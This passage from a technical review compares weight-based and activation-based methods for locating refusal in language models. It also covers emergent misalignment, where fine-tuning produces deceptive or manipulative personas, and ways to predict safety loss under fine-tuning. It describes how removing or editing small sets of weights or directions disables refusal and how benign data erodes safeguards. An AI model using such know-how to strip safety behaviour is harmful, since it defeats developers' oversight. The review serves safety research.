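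Agreement on the middle layers is also weak evidence that the two kinds of method have found the same safety mechanism. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that middle and upper layers are thought to represent meaning in general. A search for where the model represents a request's topic or language might therefore lead to the same layers.

### Choosing neurons by what they write

Researchers can also use a refusal direction to choose which weights to edit. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a word or so, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means refusal direction, d, by comparing the model's refusals with its helpful answers.

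A neuron with activation a and output weights w writes the vector aw to the residual stream. Its score is the extent of this vector along d, averaged over the refusals:

score = average of a(w·d)

Suppose d is (0, 1) and two neurons both have an activation of 2. The first has output weights (0.5, 1), so it writes (1, 2) and scores 2. The second has output weights (3, 0), so it writes the larger vector (6, 0) but scores 0, because that vector has no component along d.

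The highest-scoring neurons are the "safety neurons", and the highest-scoring attention heads on the same measure are the "refusal heads". The researchers chose another group, the "detection heads", because they attend more to the harmful word than to the harmless word in the same position.

Several tests suggest that these parts work together. Zeroing the detection heads or the safety neurons reduced what the refusal heads wrote along d far more than zeroing random parts did. The researchers also replaced the detection heads' outputs on harmful prompts with their outputs on the matched harmless prompts. In five of six models, this closed 20% to 35% of the gap in what the refusal heads wrote, and the reverse replacement closed 39% to 71%. In the sixth, Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18%, so its refusal heads seem to rely less on the detection heads.

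Chu and colleagues then strengthened the selected parts by multiplying their output weights by fixed factors. The average share of safe answers rose from 43% to about 70%, even on adversarial prompts optimized against the edited models. Accuracy on four general tests fell by about two percentage points on average. Five of the six models more often refused harmless prompts that look harmful, and Mistral's refusal rate on them rose from 31.6% to 48.3%.

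The selection of neurons was fairly repeatable. When the researchers repeated it on random subsets containing 80% of the prompt pairs, the average Jaccard overlap was between 0.72 and 0.91, depending on the model. But two such subsets share about 80% of their pairs, so this is an easier test than the one Li and colleagues ran on different datasets.

These experiments used the refusal direction to choose which weights to edit, so they cannot show that a weight search would have found the same neurons. The measure of what the refusal heads write also relies on that direction. The rise in safe answers is an independent measure, but it shows only that the selected parts affect safety. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by 1.5 has exactly the same immediate effect as multiplying its activation by 1.5, so the weight edit provides no evidence separate from an activation edit.

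A weight search might well select other neurons. A neuron that writes perpendicular to d would score zero here, but it can still affect refusal through later layers. SNIP could give its weights high scores because the gradient includes those later effects.

### From a circuit to a restricted weight edit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, also start from activations, but they train the selected weights instead of rescaling them. They aim to make a model refuse one category of request, such as requests for legal opinions, without refusing other requests more often.

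The researchers first look for a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behavior. They take the model's internal states on matched harmful and harmless prompts, move gradually from one to the other, and add up the gradients along the way. This estimates how much each MLP component affects whether the next token resembles the start of a refusal or of a helpful answer. They keep the highest-scoring share of components in every layer.

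Next, they train two copies of the model, changing only the weights attached to those components. One copy learns to begin its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal, and the other learns to begin with agreement. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives an edit,

Δ = W(refusing) − W(complying),

which they scale and add to the original model. The edit usually changes less than 5% of the weights. The subtraction cancels changes that both copies made, much as in difference-in-means.

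This subtraction comes from the weight steering method of Fierro and Roger (2025), which does not restrict the edit to a circuit. Kasliwal and colleagues used that method as a baseline for their circuit-restricted edit. For crime-related requests in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both methods raised refusal of harmful prompts from 25% to about 80%. Refusal of harmless prompts rose to 37.4% with the unrestricted edit but only to 1.8% with the restricted one.

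Restricting the edit therefore helped, but that does not show that the researchers chose the right components. To check, they repeated the procedure with the lowest-scoring components. The table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, with the rate on harmless prompts in brackets.

| Category | Gemma-3-4B, highest-scoring | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-scoring | Llama-3.2-3B, highest-scoring | Llama-3.2-3B, lowest-scoring |
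|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2% (1.2%) | 91.0% (12.8%) | 80.4% (1.8%) | 91.2% (23.8%) |
| Hate | 86.4% (1.0%) | 89.2% (1.6%) | 79.2% (1.0%) | 59.0% (1.2%) |
| Health | 47.2% (1.0%) | 82.8% (36.4%) | 34.4% (3.4%) | 21.0% (1.3%) |
| Legal | 24.4% (2.8%) | 82.0% (37.6%) | 27.8% (4.8%) | 7.6% (0.2%) |
| Sexual | 93.8% (4.6%) | 84.6% (15.4%) | 52.0% (6.2%) | 12.8% (1.0%) |

In Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring components could also produce strong refusal, but it usually caused many more refusals of harmless prompts. For hate speech, the two edits worked almost equally well. In Llama, editing the lowest-scoring components produced less refusal in four categories. In three of those, it also produced fewer refusals of harmless prompts, so the edit may have been weaker. A clearer comparison would adjust each edit's strength until both caused the same number of refusals of harmless prompts. Editing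 random components would also be a useful control.

Kasliwal and colleagues interpret the control as evidence that the circuit contains what causes refusal. The control more clearly shows that training can create refusal through weights outside the circuit. As with Chu and colleagues, the method produces part of the agreement, because activations determine which weights may change. The circuit also cannot show which layers matter most, because the method takes an equal share of components from every layer.

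The unrestricted edit could be a fairer test. If the circuit contains 5% of the weights, an edit unrelated to it should have about 5% of its squared size in those weights. A much larger share would suggest that training disproportionately changes the components that the activation search found.

### Whether the changes have the same effect

Some activation edits are algebraically equivalent to weight edits. Zhao, Li and colleagues can hold a neuron at a fixed activation either by overwriting its activation or by setting its input weights to zero and adding a constant. They prove that the two methods give the same outputs for every input, and their tests gave nearly identical results. This shows that they can store the edit in the weights, but not that searching the weights would have led them to the same edit.

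Two edits that rely on the same refusal direction can still have considerably different effects if they are not equivalent. Chu and colleagues tested three models on 100 adversarial prompts, either adding their refusal direction to the activations or strengthening the parts they had selected. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction added | Selected parts strengthened |
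|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81% | 82% | 98% |
| Mistral | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen3 | 59% | 96% | 100% |

Strengthening the parts worked better than adding the direction in all three models, perhaps because its effect depends on the prompt. A neuron that is inactive on a harmless prompt still contributes nothing after its output weights increase, whereas the added direction is the same on every prompt. The strengthened parts also included the detection heads, which the researchers chose without using the direction. The researchers did not match the strengths of the two edits, so a larger addition might have narrowed the gap.

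### Emergent misalignment in activations

Emergent misalignment is a second behavior on which the two approaches can be compared. Most of the activation evidence concerns features that resemble a character or persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, found with a sparse autoencoder. This feature steered the original model toward misalignment more effectively than any other feature tested. It was most active in the pretraining data on quotations from morally questionable characters.

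*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of such answers.

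Different training data might strengthen the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means directions from models trained on different harmful datasets and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. But the paper also reports a counterexample in two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model made the medical model more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned. The directions may be shared only when the datasets are similar, for instance when they all consist of advice.

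Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether emergently misaligned models also use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction, then inserted each head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations toward that direction. Of the 368 heads they considered, three ranked in the top five for all three versions.

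This is far more overlap than chance would produce. Three random sets of five heads out of 368 would share 0.0009 heads on average, or 0.014 if drawn only from the six layers that contained all the top heads. The comparison is still biased toward agreement, because the researchers computed all three directions from the same answers, which the medical version had generated.

They also replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.

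| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were partly interchangeable across fine-tuned versions. Inserting their outputs from one version into another recovered an average of 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

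These results describe the heads' outputs, not whether fine-tuning changed their weights. A head's output can change because its own weights changed or because its inputs from earlier layers did. To separate these causes, researchers could undo the weight changes in only those heads of the fine-tuned model.

### Emergent misalignment in weights

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced the spread of misalignment. Researchers could also use weight steering. They would train one copy of a model on harmful advice and another on sound advice, subtract one copy's weights from the other's, and add the difference to the original model. They could then record how the model's activations change to see whether the edit moves them along a persona direction.

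*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared activation and weight interventions more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf had the model process the same answer after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Repeating this in four subject areas gave four subspaces of four directions each. Their average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

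Nadaf then projected this persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But applying the same projection to the weight gradients during fine-tuning had no effect. The rate was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it.

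The model's existing weights may explain this difference. Projecting the activations removes the persona component whichever weights wrote it, while projecting the gradient only prevents new weight changes from writing along those directions. If the original model already has weights that write along them, training can activate those weights by changing their inputs. Consistent with this, three weight edits made after fine-tuning also failed to remove the misalignment. After one of these edits, about 97% of the activation pattern re-formed in the subspace the edit had cleared.

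A subspace can therefore control a behavior through activations without being an effective target in the weights. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the activation projection also prevented that model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. The projection may have blocked learning from that data more generally. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned, by contrast, still learned the narrow behavior.

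Nadaf also found that the weight changes from different kinds of harmful data are not additive. For the same total amount of data, training on four subject areas together produced more broad misalignment than merging the weight changes from separate training runs. Weight arithmetic may therefore miss effects that arise only when a model learns from several kinds of data at once.

### What a decisive comparison would need

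A decisive test would run a weight search and an activation search on the same model and prompts, without letting either use the other's results. For example, SNIP with set difference could rank neurons by adding up the scores of their weights, while an activation search ranked the same neurons by their output along a refusal direction. Researchers would then test both selections on new prompts, using the same measures of refusal and utility.

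The overlap would need a suitable chance baseline. If each search selected 1% of the neurons at random, the expected Jaccard index would be about 0.005. But if both searches select only from the same quarter of the layers, they choose 4% of the neurons there, and the expected index rises to 0.02. Random sets should therefore contain the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones. Repeating each search on new data would show how much overlap to expect when the method stays the same. A cross-method overlap of 0.3 would be high if repeated searches with each method overlapped at 0.35, but less so if they overlapped at 0.9.

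Different neurons can have the same effect, so researchers should also combine weight and activation interventions. Suppose a harmful prompt normally produces a component of 5 along the refusal direction, and deleting the selected weights lowers it to 1. Researchers could restore the component to 5 in the pruned model without changing anything else. If the model refuses again, the deleted weights probably acted through that direction. If it does not, they may have acted through something else, or they may have been the later-layer weights that respond to the direction.

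Lowering the component from 5 to 1 in the intact model would help distinguish these cases. If this weakened refusal about as much as deleting the weights did, the change along the direction could account for the whole effect. Changes of the same size along random directions would serve as controls. Repeating the procedure for an unrelated behavior, such as answering in a requested language, would show how much the two methods agree when safety is not involved.

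## Predicting the loss of safety under fine-tuning

Fine-tuned versions of the same model can differ widely in safety, so it would be useful to predict the effect of fine-tuning in advance. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, scored seven public fine-tuned models from the Llama-3.2-1B family on five safety benchmarks. The models' scores ranged from 14.2 points below to 6.2 points above those of Meta's own chat version.

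A forecast uses only the original model, the dataset and the training method, all of which exist before training. A diagnosis examines the model during or after training. It can show when to stop a run or why a model became unsafe, but testing the model's behavior is an alternative. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures lost safety as the fall in a model's mean refusal rate over seven benchmarks, which requires no search of its weights or activations. An internal measure taken after training is useful only if it takes fewer resources than such tests or explains something they don't.

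### Sparsity as a measure of brittleness

Wei and colleagues proposed that the sparsity of safety-critical weights could indicate how brittle a model's safety is. A model that stops refusing after 1% of its weights are deleted would be more brittle than one that stops only after 10% are deleted. This test needs only the original model, so it could forecast the loss of safety before any fine-tuning.

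Wei and colleagues studied only two Llama 2 models, which is too few to test the idea. For a proper test, researchers would apply the same search to a dozen or more models and record the smallest share of weights whose removal raises the attack success rate to a fixed level without much loss of utility. They would then fine-tune all the models on the same data and check whether refusal rates fall further in those with sparser safety-critical weights. Sparsity would also have to predict this drop better than simpler facts about a model, such as its size or starting refusal rate.

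The sparsity of safety-critical weights may not predict how much safety a model loses under fine-tuning. Pruning deletes weights, whereas fine-tuning shifts nearly all of them slightly and can remove refusal even when the safety-critical weights are frozen. Sparsity is also a single number per model, so it can't predict differences between datasets. For example, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca usually weakens refusal more than fine-tuning on school maths problems does.

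### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues developed a theory in which both the model and the data matter. They start from the fact that training on harmless data often weakens safety, which is puzzling if safety depends on only d directions in the space of a model's n weights. A random update should then almost never disturb safety, because on average only d/n of the update's squared length lies along those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million.

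They measure safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to a reference set of safe answers. When the weights change by a small amount Δθ, this falls by approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety data. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue sets the cost of moving along it. Moving 0.1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 costs 0.5. The same movement along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 costs 0.00005. The sensitive subspace contains all combinations of the d directions with the largest eigenvalues.

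The formula has no term proportional to Δθ because Springer and colleagues assume that the original model gives exactly the reference answers, so no small change can improve it. They also show that a weaker assumption about the size of the loss near the starting point is enough.

Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d leading eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to almost nothing.
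- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns in a way that accelerates them into the sensitive subspace. The strength of this effect, weighted by F, is at least γ.

To see what follows, treat training as a continuous process in which the weights move at velocity −g. Their acceleration is then Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t,

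Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² Hg.

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive subspace, because g starts out nearly perpendicular to it. The second term does contribute, so drift into the subspace grows as t². The loss of safety depends on the square of this drift, so it grows as t⁴ and is about γ²t⁴/8.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Both weights start at zero, and safety depends only on b, with an eigenvalue of 100. The fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. Its first gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first raises only a. But the gradient for b is −a, so b starts to rise once a has grown, and reaches about t²/2 after time t. The table compares this with a fine-tuning loss of −b, which raises b from the start.

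| Training time | b, gradient initially perpendicular | Safety loss | b, gradient overlapping from the start | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 8 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16 in the perpendicular case and by 4 in the overlapping case, but the overlapping gradient still does far more damage at every time shown. Under the quartic law, the loss grows slowly at first and then steeply, which Springer and colleagues offer as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden.

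### Limits of the quartic law

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their result applies only when a model and dataset meet all three parts of the condition. Their experiments support the first part, since a few eigenvalues dominated their estimate of the Fisher matrix. They did not measure the curvature coupling, which they think would take too much computation for a large model. They also did not track safety during training to see whether the loss grew as t⁴.

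It may be possible to estimate the coupling roughly. The difference between the gradients at two nearby settings of the weights approximates Hg, which avoids computing H itself. Dot products between Hg and the gradients on safe answers would then indicate how strongly the coupling affects safety. This prediction could be made before fine-tuning, because it needs only the original model and the dataset.

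The law also holds for at most a limited period early in training. At the beginning, any small overlap between g and the sensitive subspace produces a drift proportional to t, which outweighs the t² drift. Later, the approximation for Δθ is no longer accurate.

The proof has a gap within this period too. Its formula for the loss has an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³. When t is 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001, so the error could be larger than the effect. A more careful treatment might remove this term, but the proof as written does not establish quartic growth for small t. The sensitive subspace may also rotate as the weights change. Springer and colleagues show that this rotation introduces a correction proportional to t², the same order as the drift, so the law holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

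Measured safety loss levels off. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% after preference training for safety. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised it to 67.0%, and using 5,000 examples raised it to only 67.9%. Fifty times as much training would multiply a quantity that grows as t⁴ by 6.25 million. The ASR is a different measure from log-probability and cannot exceed 100%, but nearly all the increase came within the first 100 examples, so any growth law would have to apply within that range.

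### The Overlap Score

To test their theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an Overlap Score for each result:

OS = vᵀFv,

where v is the change in a weight matrix, compressed by a random projection to 4,096 numbers. They estimated F from 100 safe answers, compressed in the same way. Apart from a factor of 2, this is the formula for the predicted loss of safety.

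A judge model also rated the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the datasets consists of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers selected because their gradients resemble those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
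| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. The financial and medical advice scored about as high as the openly harmful examples, while the first three datasets scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which made both models considerably more harmful but whose score was not clearly higher than the benign group's. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise or that Alpaca is too diverse.

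The score may reflect the type of dataset more than how much fine-tuning on it damages safety. Springer and colleagues place GSM8K in the low-scoring benign group, but full fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harm score to 3.42, much closer to the result for risky financial advice than for dialogue summaries.

For LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. The LoRA results also suggest that fine-tuning does not always reduce safety, since LLaMA's harmfulness did not increase after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school maths.

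Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the score depends on the weight change, which is known only after training. It is therefore a diagnosis that can be made before safety testing, but only after fine-tuning.

A simpler way to diagnose a loss of safety is to run the fine-tuned model on the same 100 safe answers and measure directly how much less likely they have become, which the score only approximates. Doubling the size of a weight change also quadruples the score, whatever the change's direction. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the size of an update could matter more than its direction, so comparing the score with size alone would show whether the Fisher matrix adds anything.

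The score could serve as a forecast if it were computed from the first gradient instead of the finished weight change. This could work for datasets whose gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start. But the Alignment Instability Condition concerns datasets whose first gradient barely overlaps with that subspace, and the forecast would wrongly indicate that training on them is safe.

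### Scoring individual training examples

Some examples in a harmless dataset may reduce a model's safety much more than others. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate each example's contribution from its gradient. They first obtain two reference directions in weight space. The danger direction is the weight change from training the model on unsafe answers, and the safety direction is the change from additional preference training for safety. Moving the weights along the danger direction steadily reduced safety, and moving them along the safety direction increased it.

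The researchers then tracked the weights of three models during fine-tuning on each of two harmless datasets. In all six combinations, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, so fine-tuning did not simply reverse the safety training. The training methods could explain part of this contrast, however, because supervised fine-tuning produced both the weight changes in the harmless runs and the danger direction, while preference training produced the safety direction.

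When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its drift along the danger direction rose quickly from 0 to 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score fell below 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues infer that the model can drift somewhat before its safety fails rapidly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety declined more evenly during training on Alpaca.

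The slow start in safety loss fits the quartic law, but the drift was fastest at the beginning, so it does not follow the predicted t² pattern. This does not directly contradict the law, because the danger direction is not the Fisher matrix's sensitive subspace. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the activations of three models, where the refusal direction rotated most early in training, such as during the first pass through the data.

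For each example, the risk score adds up the following difference over all the matrices that LoRA modifies:

cos(ΔW, danger direction) − cos(ΔW, safety direction),

where ΔW is the change that one training step on the example would make. If these cosines were 0.10 and −0.02 for one matrix, that matrix would contribute 0.12. Using cosines removes the effect of the update's size, which would otherwise give examples with short answers higher scores.

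The score predicts the risk of a new dataset, but finding the two directions requires earlier training runs. The score also works best when the gradients come from a version of the model whose safety is especially easy to disturb, which may be a checkpoint from an earlier fine-tuning run.

It may be possible to get similar information with less computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that the dot product between an example's training step and the danger direction is approximately proportional to how much more likely the example's answer is under the harmfully trained model than under the original. Running both models on the example would measure this without any gradients, although the match to the final score is less exact because that score uses cosines.

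### Drift, distortion and interference in activations

*RefusalGuard* uses three kinds of measure to describe how fine-tuning changes a model relative to its original refusal cone, the region of directions that control refusal.

Directional drift measures how strongly harmful prompts still activate the original cone. Suppose the cone lies in the first two of three coordinates and a harmful prompt produces the activation (3, 4, 12). The activation's projection onto those two coordinates has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between the activation and its projection is 5/13, or 0.38. If fine-tuning changes the activation to (1.5, 2, 12), the length falls to 2.5 and the cosine to 0.20.

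Geometric distortion measures how much the cone itself has changed, by finding the cone again in the fine-tuned model and comparing the subspaces that the old and new cones span. It ranges from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for perpendicular ones. A related measure tracks whether harmful prompts still activate several of the cone's directions or now activate only one or two.

Interference estimates how much of the next training step's effect on a harmful prompt's activation would lie in the refusal subspace:

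length of the change within the subspace / length of the whole change

A change of length 5 inside the subspace and 12 outside it would give a ratio of 5/13, or 0.38. A random change would give about 0.035 if the subspace had five dimensions out of 4,096. The ratio ignores sign, so a change that strengthened refusal could have as high a ratio as one that weakened it. The estimate also treats the activation as if training adjusted it directly, so it doesn't account for how much the harmful prompt's input overlaps with the training inputs.

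*RefusalGuard* tracks these measures in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct during training on ten harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated the original cone less and less, the cone moved away from its original position, and interference rose sharply. The ASR rose at the same time, reaching 69% to 75% on three benchmarks after LoRA training.

*RefusalGuard* describes the measures as closely tracking the ASR, but that does not show they change first. In a single run, almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the ASR. To give early warning, a measure taken at one checkpoint would have to predict the ASR at a later checkpoint better than the current ASR does. The test would also be more informative with harmless fine-tuning data, since a content filter could have flagged ten openly harmful examples before training.

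Researchers can use drift and distortion only to diagnose a loss of safety, not to predict it, because both measures require a model that has already changed. Interference might predict the loss, since it requires only a gradient, which can be computed on the original model. To establish this, researchers would have to show that datasets with higher initial interference later do more damage to safety.

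The total drift of a model's activations from those of the original model predicts safety poorly. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), training on a harmless task moved the activations further than harmful training that limited the movement, but only the harmful training restored harmful abilities. This result covers movement in any direction, so movement along the refusal cone could still predict loss of safety. However, Han and Takahashi found only a weak association between drift of the refusal direction and loss of safety in 20 models.

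Part of the weak association might come from how safety was measured. The Llama group included an "abliterated" model, altered to remove refusal, that scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat version. If the benchmark average barely changes when refusal is removed, it may also miss much of the effect of drift in the refusal direction.

Activations have one advantage over weights for comparing models trained on different subjects. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) examines pairs of LoRA updates trained on the same subject, one with additional safety data and one without. The difference between the two updates, which shows how the safety data changed the weights, had little in common across subjects (cosine 0.028). The effect on activations was more consistent. When the paper's repair method made a new LoRA update safer, activations on harmful prompts moved 36.7 units along the original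 refusal direction in one late layer, while those on harmless questions moved only 6.1. A single refusal direction may therefore work for comparisons across subjects, where a single direction in weight space would not.

### Forecasting from the training data

Wang, Hu and colleagues predict the loss of safety without locating refusal in the model. For each training prompt, they measure the original model's refusal loss, the average negative log-probability per token that it assigns to a fixed refusal sentence. A low loss means that the model is inclined to refuse the prompt. Training it to give a helpful answer to such a prompt pushes against refusal.

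One study compared four versions of the same 100 harmless examples. The answers were identical, but the prompts differed in how strongly they inclined the model to refuse. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version in the same way, then scored its answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

| Refusal loss before training | Training prompts refused before training | Harm score after training |
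|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

A loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.30 for each token of the refusal sentence, and a loss of 0.26 corresponds to 0.77. Training on the original examples left the harm score at 1.00, compared with 1.01 before any training. The order is exactly as expected, but it comes from one model and one random seed, and the four datasets were designed to differ in refusal loss.

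Initial refusal predicted ASR much less well when the datasets differed in other ways. Across nine other sets of harmless examples, the share of prompts that the model refused before training had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the ASR afterward. Two of the sets had initial refusal rates of 94% and 91%, but training on them produced an ASR of 5% and 69%, respectively. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a superficial pattern in the prompts let the model learn when to answer without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. They have no measure that would detect such a pattern in an arbitrary dataset before training.

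In terms of the earlier formula for a single training step, refusal loss estimates how strongly the training answer pushes against refusal, but not how much a new prompt's input overlaps with the training input. Combining refusal loss with a measure of activation overlap might therefore predict the loss of safety better than either alone.

Whole weight updates barely distinguished riskier fine-tuning data from safer data in an experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues. They trained models on 100 harmless examples, using either the original wording or a riskier rewording that elicited refusal. They then compared the resulting updates to attention's value matrices with those from two openly harmful datasets. The updates from the reworded examples had cosine similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 with the harmful updates, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for the original wording. The gap widened when they kept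 only the 5% of weights where the reworded and original updates differed most, but finding those weights required training on both versions first.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast misalignment from the training data. A language model rated how coherently and how broadly a dataset would push a model toward misbehavior such as deception or sycophancy. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each kind of misbehavior had emerged in other training runs and how prone the target model already was to it.

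The researchers tested the statistical model on language models and datasets they had not used to fit it. When they paired a case in which misbehavior increased with one in which it did not, the statistical model gave the first case a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, and guessing would score 50%. The study measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions and did not cover refusal, so the method might be worse at predicting the loss of safety training.

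Chen, Lee and colleagues also found that the dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model did. The target model's starting tendency to misbehave only weakly predicted them. If the same holds for refusal, then sparsity or any other property of the model alone could predict only a small part of the damage.

### Comparing weight and activation predictors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their risk score with activation-based predictors. They used each method to rank the examples in Dolly and Alpaca, took five subsets of 1,000 examples each, ranging from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each subset. If a ranking is good, ASR should fall steadily from the first subset to the last, with a large gap between the two.

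They tested two versions of their score, with danger directions from two collections of unsafe answers, Aegis and BeaverTails. Among the other methods, LARF compares activations in safety-sensitive layers. Bi-Anchor compares each example with harmful and safe reference examples, using either activations or gradients. Self-Inf-N looks for examples with unusual gradients. The last method, a reward model, rates the safety of the text and needs no access to the model being fine-tuned.

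The table averages the gap over three models and two datasets.

| Method | What it examines | Mean gap in ASR (percentage points) | Steady decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score (BeaverTails) | Weight gradients | 55.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Risk score (Aegis) | Weight gradients | 44.5 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | Text | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | Activations | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchor | Weight gradients | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
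| Self-Inf-N | Weight gradients | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchor | Activations | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |

A random ranking would put five subsets in perfect order only once in 120 attempts on average, so ten successes out of twelve are strong evidence that the risk score is informative. The two weakest gradient methods did much worse than LARF, so the design of a method matters at least as much as whether it uses weights or activations, and the results do not show that weights are generally better.

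LARF also produced the largest single gap, for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, where its highest-risk subset led to an ASR of 84.2% and its lowest-risk subset to 1.1%. But it failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the low-risk subsets did slightly more damage than the high-risk ones. The reward model separated the extremes more reliably, and its average gap almost matched that of the Aegis version of the risk score. Most of the difference between the riskiest and safest examples may therefore be visible in the text itself, with gradients helping mainly to rank the examples in between.

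The methods did not have equal resources, because the risk score relied on preparatory training with thousands of unsafe answers and on carefully chosen starting points. With a less sensitive starting point, its gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly fell from 68.7 to 37.3 percentage points. However, the preparation does not have to be repeated for every model. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the subsets correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scores from LoRA gradients worked for full fine-tuning. In Llama, even the lowest-risk subset led to an ASR of 28%, so the transferred scores ranked the subsets by risk but did not identify data that was safe to use.

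## Protecting located structure during later fine-tuning

A constraint on fine-tuning protects a model only if whoever runs the training wants the model to stay safe, because someone who wanted to remove the safeguards would leave the constraint out. A hospital that adapts a chat model to medical questions wants the model to stay safe, and so does a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. In these cases, knowing where refusal is located may help to preserve it. Some methods use this knowledge to restrict changes to the weights, and others to restrict changes to the activations.

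### Freezing safety-critical weights

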